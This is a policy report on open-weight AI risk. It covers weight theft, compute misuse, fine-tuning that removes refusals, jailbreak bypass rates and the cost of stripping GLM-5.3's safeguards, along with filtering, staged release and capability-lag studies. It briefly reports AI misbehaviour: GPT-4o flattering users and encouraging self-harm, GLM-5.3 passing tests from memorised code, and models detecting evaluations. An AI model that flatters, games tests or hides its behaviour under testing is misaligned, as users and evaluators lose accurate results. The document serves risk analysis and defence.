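# Open-weight AI and its threat models: stolen weights, misused compute and harmful use

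## Weights, compute and the parts of a threat model

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all released open-weight models, and OpenAI has released a family called gpt-oss while keeping its leading models closed. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and change the model without the developer's permission. This is useful to a university lab studying how models work, or a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company. It is also useful to people who want to do harm, though how much open release helps them has long been disputed.

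People who worry about AI misuse see the danger in different places. Some fear the theft of weights that developers keep secret. Others worry about misuse of the computing power needed to train and run models, or about harmful uses of models that anyone can already get. These threats need different remedies.

### How a model is made and run

Most current AI models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights by feeding the network examples from a huge dataset. Whenever the network's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This first stage of training, called pre-training, repeats the process over billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised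 chips for weeks or months. The developer then has a file containing the weights. For the largest models it runs to terabytes, but people can copy it like any other file.

Inference means running the trained model to get outputs. The weights stay fixed while the hardware passes a user's question through the model's layers to compute an answer. Answering a question costs far less than training the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Those figures are old, and newer models that work through long chains of reasoning use much more computing per question. Still, the developer pays for training only once, and every copy of the weights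 contains the result.

"Compute" means the chips and computing time used to train or run a model. Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the compute to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needed at least eight data-centre chips, together costing about $200,000, not including the servers. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights could run on a personal computer.

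Fine-tuning comes between training and inference, and is the further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or on text in a language that the original data barely covered. It needs far less data and compute than pre-training because it adjusts existing weights instead of learning them from scratch.

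Developers also use fine-tuning to build safeguards against misuse into the weights, for example by training the model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Other safeguards are outside the model, such as software that screens requests and answers, staff who look for patterns of abuse, and account bans.

Which of these an attacker has to get past depends on how they reach the model. Users of a closed model have no access to its weights. They send questions to servers that the developer controls, typically under an account, and the developer can screen both the questions and the answers. As Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, the developer can also update the filters later, withdraw access or shut the system down. Someone who has the weights can run the model on a machine of their choosing, where the developer sees none of the questions. They can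 also leave out any filter the developer supplied. Only the refusals trained into the weights then remain, and the user can try to remove those by fine-tuning.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they already have, how they would proceed and what harm would follow. The practice comes from computer security. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), threat modeling for AI aims to produce "realistic descriptions of the most plausible pathways to harm" and the damage to expect from each. Without a threat model, the claim that an AI model is dangerous is hard to dispute or act on.

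Analysts tend to be vaguest about what the attacker already has. Zhang divides this into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field in question, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. The phrase "low-skilled actor", used in developers' safety policies, specifies almost none of them. Zhang contrasts it with the policy of Magic, an AI company, which describes someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of compute. This description makes clear who the attacker is, even if readers disagree about whether that person would succeed.

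The route to harm matters as much. Security specialists often describe a cyberattack as a "kill chain", a sequence in which each stage depends on the ones before. The defence company Lockheed Martin's version has seven stages, beginning with reconnaissance of the target, and a defender can stop the attack by breaking the sequence at any stage. AI may help at several stages and be irrelevant at others. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly states that the path to catastrophic harms involves many things outside the model.

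Most of the cases that matter for open weights involve one of four attackers: a lone novice, a criminal group, a state or an insider. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints RAND's categories of attacking operation, which supply most of the figures below.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
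| Lone novice | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| Criminal group | About 10 professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Established tools and servers for attacks |
| State, routine operation | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | State infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| State, top priority | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same, plus access built up over decades |
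| Insider | Often 1 | Varies | Far less than a criminal group | Legitimate access to sensitive systems |

The fit is approximate because RAND drew up its categories to describe break-ins at AI companies. Its weakest attacker has limited professional experience in information security, which a true novice lacks. RAND also has a category between the novice and the criminal group, for a single capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000 to spend.

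These attackers want different things from an AI model. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that unskilled people become able to carry out attacks that were beyond them, whereas criminal groups gain speed and volume at lower overhead. States already have the skills and mostly gain a faster pace of operations. Insiders differ from the others because their advantage is access. An insider might be an engineer at an AI company or a member of a university group with a valid account on a shared computing cluster, and both will pass a login check that keeps strangers out.

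The four also do not work in isolation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which people without that skill can then download. What a novice "already has" therefore includes anything more capable people have published.

### Three accounts of where the danger lies

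In the first account, theft of secret weights, an attacker obtains a copy of weights that a developer has kept to itself, and the harm follows from having that copy. RAND worries about this because training a model takes more resources than running it. The weights embody the compute, data and improvements in method that went into training. An attacker who has them doesn't need to assemble all of that again, and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and enough compute for inference. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and possible to infer from them. It grades a developer's defences on a scale of five security levels, from SL1 to SL5, by the strength of attacker they could withstand. RAND limits its argument to unpublished models, because guarding particular copies of a published model has no value.

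The second account is misuse of compute, in which the attacker needs computing power or takes it. This account appeals to people who want a practical point of control, because advanced chips are physical objects that a seller can count. But "misuse of compute" has three senses, and arguments about it go wrong when they switch between them.

Misuse of compute can mean three things. In the first, an attacker who has no adequate model uses a great deal of compute to train a dangerous one. In the second, the attacker already has a model and needs compute to run it at harmful scale, either by operating many copies or by keeping a few working for a long time. The third is stealing computing power, for example by hijacking an account on a cluster, or by using stolen keys or abusing free credits, both of which Solaiman and colleagues mention in passing. The owner then suffers a loss even if the thief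 uses the chips for something mundane, such as mining cryptocurrency.

The distinction matters because the defences differ. A government hoping to detect a secret training run would look for large concentrations of chips running for weeks. A company whose cluster accounts keep getting hijacked needs better passwords and closer attention to its bills. The senses can also combine, as when someone steals cluster time to run a model at scale. Fine-tuning is a borderline case. Removing the refusals from a downloaded model is a kind of training, but it takes far less compute than making a model, so it fits better in the account that follows.

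In the threat model of harmful use, an attacker uses a model they don't need to steal to hurt someone. This is usually a downloaded open-weight model, but a closed model accessed through an ordinary account can also be used if the attacker gets around its safeguards. Whether harm results then depends on whether the attacker can find the skills, materials, money and victims they still need.

### Finding the bottleneck

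We can sort these accounts in any particular case by asking which input, if removed, would stop a given attacker. That input is the bottleneck. Tse and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the model capabilities that most directly determine whether a harm can happen. Here, anything the attacker depends on can be a bottleneck, including a chip, a laboratory or a bank account. An input counts as removed only if the attacker can't get a substitute, so taking away one of twenty interchangeable tools doesn't count.

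Suppose three people run a phishing operation, posing as a bank in emails to collect passwords. They have a laptop and a small open-weight model that runs on it. They have bought a list of email addresses, rented a server for a fake login page and found people willing to let stolen money pass through their own bank accounts. The model writes fluent emails in the recipients' language. Some recipients type their passwords into the fake page, and the gang logs in to the real bank and moves the money.

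Better security at AI companies would not stop this gang, which never needed a secret model. Limits on data-centre chips would not affect its laptop, which it could replace cheaply second-hand. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but even if someone could, the gang would download a different one, get a closed service to draft a polite payment reminder, which looks like ordinary office work, or write the emails by hand, as phishing gangs did for years. The emails might be fewer and clumsier, but the operation would go on. The gang's bottleneck is at the bank. The operation would be in much more trouble if the bank required a physical security key at each login, because a stolen password would not be enough to log in. It would also fail if the gang lost the accounts that receive the money.

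If the same three people instead wanted to hold ten thousand live telephone conversations at once in cloned voices, the laptop would be useless and they would have to rent or steal servers. Compute would then be a bottleneck in the second sense, and perhaps the third. Whether compute is a bottleneck depends on both the attacker and the plan, so the answer for one case does not carry over to phishing in general, let alone to AI.

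The test is also limited because it shows what would stop an attack but not what makes one easier or more common. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, suggested that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant cyber risk that open weights add in the near term. This is compatible with the example, since even a model that isn't the bottleneck can let a gang send more convincing emails to more people.

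### Marginal risk

Capturing that kind of effect requires a second idea, marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Those include search engines, closed models and models that people have already downloaded.

NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with the same kind of model kept closed, and greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. When the question is whether to restrict a future release, the risk must also go beyond what already published weights allow. A release adds the most risk when it gives an attacker an input they were missing. The gang with the laptop gains almost nothing from one more small model that writes emails about as well as the last.

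Judging a release by the risk it adds appeals to defenders of open release because it keeps regulators from blaming a new model for harms that were already possible. Zhang points out that the comparison needs an agreed baseline, which is often difficult to establish, and a developer who chooses a generous baseline can make almost any release look harmless. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), recommends weighing absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could push capability to a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. Tse and colleagues give the same warning. If each of ten releases raises some risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the risk ends up 63 per cent higher than it began, even though an assessor who compared each release only with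 its predecessor would have found an increase of just 5 per cent each time.

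## What changes when a model's weights are published

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or filter the use of copies other people hold, ban the people using them, or patch or withdraw those copies. The company can still do all of this on its own servers, and many users will stay there because that is easier than running a large model themselves, but someone planning an attack has good reason to use a copy outside the company's control.

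### The controls a developer loses

Developers monitor their services partly to learn what attackers are doing. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, publishes some of its findings on misuse. In November 2025 it described how a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic (2026) reported that by September 2026 this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A developer can't trace such a pattern among people running downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs instead, such as abuse of comparable closed models and altered versions that people post publicly. Neither sign would reveal someone who downloads a model without telling anyone.

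Filters are just as easy to avoid, since someone running the weights on their own computer can choose not to use them. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, still recommends publishing filters along with the weights. It argues that filters prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give honest companies something to build into their products. Hidden marks that label text and images as AI-generated have the same weakness as filters. A closed service can add them to everything it produces, but someone running their own copy of the model can leave them out.

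A developer can ban users of a hosted model by closing their accounts. Once the weights are published, it has only the licence, which is hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Platforms that distribute models and cloud companies that run them for customers can take over some of the lost control by asking customers who they are and watching for abuse. However, they can do this only for people who use their services, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

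A developer cannot withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but everyone who has the old one decides whether to switch.

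An attacker who benefits from a fault in a downloaded model won't switch to a corrected version. This matters most for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. Anthropic invites security researchers to report jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that could help hackers, and it can then change its filters for every user at once. But a jailbreak for a downloaded model will keep working on that copy.

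Withdrawing a model is the weakest control after release, though it still has some use. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a developer who stops offering downloads slows the model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the harmful model obsolete sooner. Neither step affects the copies already in circulation.

These losses are permanent because a copy of the weights works without contacting the developer, doesn't wear out, and can easily be duplicated. Nobody keeps a register of who has copies. A government could make possession illegal, but it would then have to find the files on private disks in every country where people had downloaded them. Publication can't be undone, so a developer that waits can still choose later whether to publish.

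The danger from a model can still change after its weights are published. People write better software around the same weights, so the model can do more than it could when its developer tested it. Anthropic mentions PentAGI, a freely available program that automates the stages of a cyberattack, as one such tool. Meanwhile, software makers fix flaws that the model could once have exploited. An old model may therefore become more or less useful to attackers, and its developer can do little about it.

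### Why further training can undo refusals

Published weights include the refusals that developers trained into the model, but these are easy to remove. A model learns most of what it knows during pre-training. Developers teach it to refuse afterwards, with far less data, and this mainly changes how it responds to requests. Its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or computer networks stays in the weights. Someone can teach it to answer again by training it further on different examples, which takes little data because the model already knows the subject.

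Researchers have tried to build refusals that fine-tuning can't remove, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo the current methods in minutes with only dozens of training examples. Other researchers have tried to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues report that these techniques tend to hide the knowledge rather than erase it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can realistically hope only to make removing them expensive.

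Refusals can also disappear by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on harmless radiology reports may weaken them, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often fail to detect this. People also often remove them deliberately. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

A model's size gives some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning those models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But attackers may need fewer resources than this suggests, as was the case with a large Chinese model in 2026.

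### GLM-5.3 and its eleven-day delay

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model capable enough to justify withholding the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. The business news site KrASIA reported that Z.ai would limit the most sensitive functions to partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

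Such a delay could let the partners look for weak refusals while Z.ai was still able to correct them, and search for security flaws before everyone else had the same tool. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training went out with the weights. Screening and monitoring work only where somebody chooses to run them, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the published model.

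Eleven days is a short head start for that kind of work. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Even they had less than five months before GLM-5.3 became available to anyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest models for hacking. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

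Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Its researchers gave the model two groups of tasks in isolated environments. Both groups involved building exploits, code that takes advantage of a security flaw. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the results with those of Mythos Preview.

| Task | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete exploit for a known bug in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
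| Take full control of how an open-source program runs (100 tasks) | 4 per cent | 6 per cent |

Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero on the second group, as did Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. In a separate trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

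Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then tested whether GLM-5.3's safeguards would keep attackers from using these abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they report that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated attacks. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, which is a little more than RAND allows its weakest attacker for a whole operation and a trivial sum for a criminal group. Only one person has to pay this, because that person can then share the altered weights.

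Better refusal training might have lowered the bypass rate, but it would do much less to change the $1,200 figure, because a determined user can train refusals out again. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that Anthropic screens queries to its closed models with automated systems. Some of the attacks on Claude may therefore have been stopped by a filter, which anyone running a downloaded model can leave out. The test gives a fair picture of what an attacker faces, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic trains better refusals than Z.ai.

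Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits commercially from evidence that open models are dangerous. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provides some support for Anthropic's claims. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits, and it later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The US government has its own rivalry with China, but it doesn't sell a competing model. The bypass rates are Anthropic's own figures, so they deserve more caution than the claim that the model is good at hacking.

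### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can try to filter dangerous information out of a model's training data so that people can't later retrain the model to reveal it. Filtering has the best experimental support of any safeguard for open weights.

The main experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of them, it removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. To simulate an attack, it then fine-tuned these filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the amount in three thousand books.

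The models trained on filtered data resisted retraining more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added defences after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. An attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, which is much harder than getting a model to discuss a subject covered in its training data.

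In tests, a filtered model could still use the missing information when it was included in the prompt. Someone who owns 300 million tokens of relevant text could therefore skip the fine-tuning and have the model read the important documents. A model with web search might find some of them itself. Filtering therefore protects most against novices who don't know what to look for.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about 46 times as many as the models in the experiment. Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know whether larger models need more thorough filtering. They also report that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers publish too little about what they remove for outsiders to work out why one filter succeeds and another fails.

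Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of biology. Detailed knowledge about a dangerous pathogen appears in a limited set of documents, and a developer can remove many of them without making the model worse at office work. Breaking into software draws on the same understanding as writing and repairing it. An explanation of how a program mishandles memory, for example, helps both the person fixing the bug and the person exploiting it. If a developer removed all such material, the model would program badly and few people would want it. Removing only the explicit instructions may not be enough, because models can work out general facts from scattered information. Practice during training can also build skills that no document spells out, as it did for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

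Filtering is one part of a larger research agenda. Casper and colleagues group sixteen open technical problems under training data, training methods that resist tampering, tests of what tampering can achieve, staged release, and ways of tracing models after publication. Tse and colleagues describe other early ideas, such as training a model to keep a dangerous skill in a separate part that the developer leaves out of the release, or encrypting the weights so that they run only with authorisation. Researchers have demonstrated the first idea only at small scale, and nobody has shown that the second works on a frontier model.

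### Attacking the model before release

Before publishing a model, a developer can also find out how dangerous it could become by testing the version an attacker could make. That version may be very different from the one the developer ships.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, researchers let the model browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

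The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below the "High" capability level in its safety policy for both subjects. gpt-oss might have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study was reassuring because the closed model used for comparison was below the company's danger level. A developer in GLM-5.3's position could not make that argument. Its model came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because it thought the model too dangerous. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's staff had skills and training methods that few attackers could match in 2025, but attackers have unlimited time and will have better tools later. Tse and colleagues add that frontier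 models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes any result harder to trust.

The UK AI Security Institute ranks filtering training data and auditing with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. An outside auditor would help with the problem that OpenAI was judging its own product. But an audit doesn't make a model safer by itself, so if the result is bad, the developer has to fix the model or withhold the weights.

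### Why the baseline keeps rising

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that already existed, as the marginal-risk standard requires. The problem is that once gpt-oss was public, it became part of the baseline, so any small addition it had made to what people could do in biology no longer counted against later models.

A marginal-risk test compares a new model with what anyone can already download. Suppose another company finishes a model that builds exploits about as well as GLM-5.3. Publishing it would add little to what is already available, so the test would allow its release, even though the same model would have been a huge jump a year earlier. New releases can raise the baseline, but it can't fall, because nobody can take back the earlier ones.

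Closed models can raise the baseline too. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for those well below it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If closed models keep improving and open ones stay that far behind, every open release can look unremarkable for its time even as the absolute danger rises. Comparing an open model with an equally capable closed one also understates the open model's risk, because it is harder to get an exploit from a service that screens requests than from a copy with its safeguards removed.

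The standard is still a sensible way to judge a single release. If a dangerous ability is already available, forbidding one more model that has it does little to protect anyone, and it takes a useful tool away from people who would use it well. But the standard works badly as the only rule, because it doesn't limit how much danger is acceptable. That requires a second test with a fixed limit, and Tse and colleagues propose that developers also review periodically whether the accumulated rise in capability calls for a new threshold. A fixed limit matters most for the first developer to reach it, because once one company has published a model beyond the limit, the others can truthfully say that withholding theirs would change little.

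### What openness is good for

A fixed limit would sometimes keep useful models from the public, so anyone setting one has to consider the benefits of open release. Several of these benefits exist because a release is permanent, which also worries critics.

Privacy is the most practical benefit of published weights. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines and keep medical or legal records there. It can also use the model where the internet connection is poor. Vonk, who worries about GLM-5.3, usually argues for running models at home because nobody can then take the model away, raise its price or quietly change it.

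Researchers need that stability as well. If a developer updates a closed model halfway through a study, nobody can repeat the first half. Some work on how models reason, or on why they misbehave, also requires direct access to the weights and to what happens inside the model as it runs. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a near-frontier model. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its model, but without the training data and code they can't reproduce how the developer made it.

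The political argument for open models is about concentrated power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, in the same report on Anthropic's warning, calls preventing it the clearest case for them. If a few companies control the best AI, they decide who may use it and for what. Hugging Face ran into this in 2026 while investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from outside the US.

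Open weights spread this power unevenly. A small company or a university may be able to download a frontier model but not afford the chips to run it well, and it still depends on someone else to train the next one. The economic benefits are also hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI itself and had to infer its value from older research on open-source software and open science. The most vocal people in the debate aren't neutral either. Jensen Huang, for example, wants more American open models, and he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips they run on.

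How much the benefits of open release should count depends partly on how bad the harm turns out to be. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who defends open release, revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. Lambert had expected more security incidents and a faster rise in risk, but no sudden change in kind. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. At the end of that month, Lambert still largely held to the argument but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" was a poor word for the expensive work ahead.

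### Releasing in stages

Proposals for tiered release try to keep most of these benefits while giving up fewer controls at once. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The steps between a closed service and a free download include letting vetted researchers study the model on the developer's servers, offering it to paying customers under supervision, and giving the weights only to approved users. At each step, the developer can look for unexpected misuse and halt further release if it finds any.

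A developer can end a researcher's access to a model on its own servers by closing their account. Sharing the weights is harder to reverse, even if only approved users receive them, because one of them can pass on a copy and turn a restricted release into an open one.

Tse and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme, in a framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai jointly wrote and published in November 2026. It sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has modified the model for harmful use. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone, the developer suspends release. The framework sets the danger threshold at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer can still catch some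 misuse after launch.

The framework places a model by weighing what it can do, who could get hold of it and where they might use it against society's ability to absorb the harm. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, if software makers have fixed more flaws or companies that make DNA to order have started checking what customers ask for. This gives developers a reason to delay publication even if the model itself gets no safer. The framework also relies heavily on the judgement of the developer, who usually wants to publish.

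The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release in practice, but its own reasoning makes the example less reassuring. It states that the risk remaining after publication depends largely on whether the model's safety training survives further training, and Vonk put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at $1,200.

Any scheme of this kind also needs other developers to follow it. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that the industry had no common standard, so one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. They cite Meta, which had a safety framework but published its newest open-weight models without showing how they measured up to it. A careful developer controls only its own releases, and attackers can use the most capable model that any developer publishes.

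## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In late 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models of two to seven months earlier. The estimates vary because evaluators test different skills and measure the lag differently. People worried about misuse can use the lag to predict roughly how soon anyone will be able to download models with abilities that only closed models have today.

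### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, an evaluator gives open and closed models the same tests, finds the first closed model that scored at least as well as the open one, and compares their release dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model at the same level. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when the lag reached 93 days.

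Other well-known open models had longer lags at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December 2026.

The research group Epoch AI smooths out these jumps by averaging. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the leading closed model was no better. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch re-estimated them many times from random resamples of the results. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these re-estimates. The average lag was four months. Changing only this rule, to require that the open model's main score be higher than the closed model's, raised the average lag to six months.

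### What the number leaves out

The choice of tests can matter even more. Z.ai claimed that its open model GLM-5.2 was about as good at coding as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that on a public test of repairing real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Epoch finds that open models generally do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because developers of open models work harder at raising scores on public tests.

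Models may also remember the answers to tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether memory makes open-weight models' lag look longer or shorter.

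Results also depend on the token budget and prompt that the tester gives each model. Lyptus Research measures a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours on this measure when Lyptus let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. Giving one model a larger budget than another could create or hide an apparent lag of many months. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

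Leading developers sometimes withhold their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, and outside evaluators can't measure those models. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one is therefore probably larger than any published estimate, though attackers can't use the unreleased models either. CAISI turned off the outer safeguards of closed models when it measured their abilities, so its scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them.

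### The British study of hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in two ways.

The tests began with 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding flaws in programs, attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what software does without seeing its source code. AISI judged 18 of the tasks suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which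 came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI then had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. According to TechInformed, the attacker scouts the network, breaks into a web application, steals passwords, moves between machines and finally copies out data. The later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work.

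Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models, so it is plausible but not firmly established that the gap has narrowed. AISI gives less weight to the network attack than to the narrow tasks, because it used fewer networks and couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was unable to keep a long plan going. The network also had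 no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The open models were much cheaper to run, as the table shows. The figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed.

| Cost comparison in AISI's study | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run at the network attack | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 |
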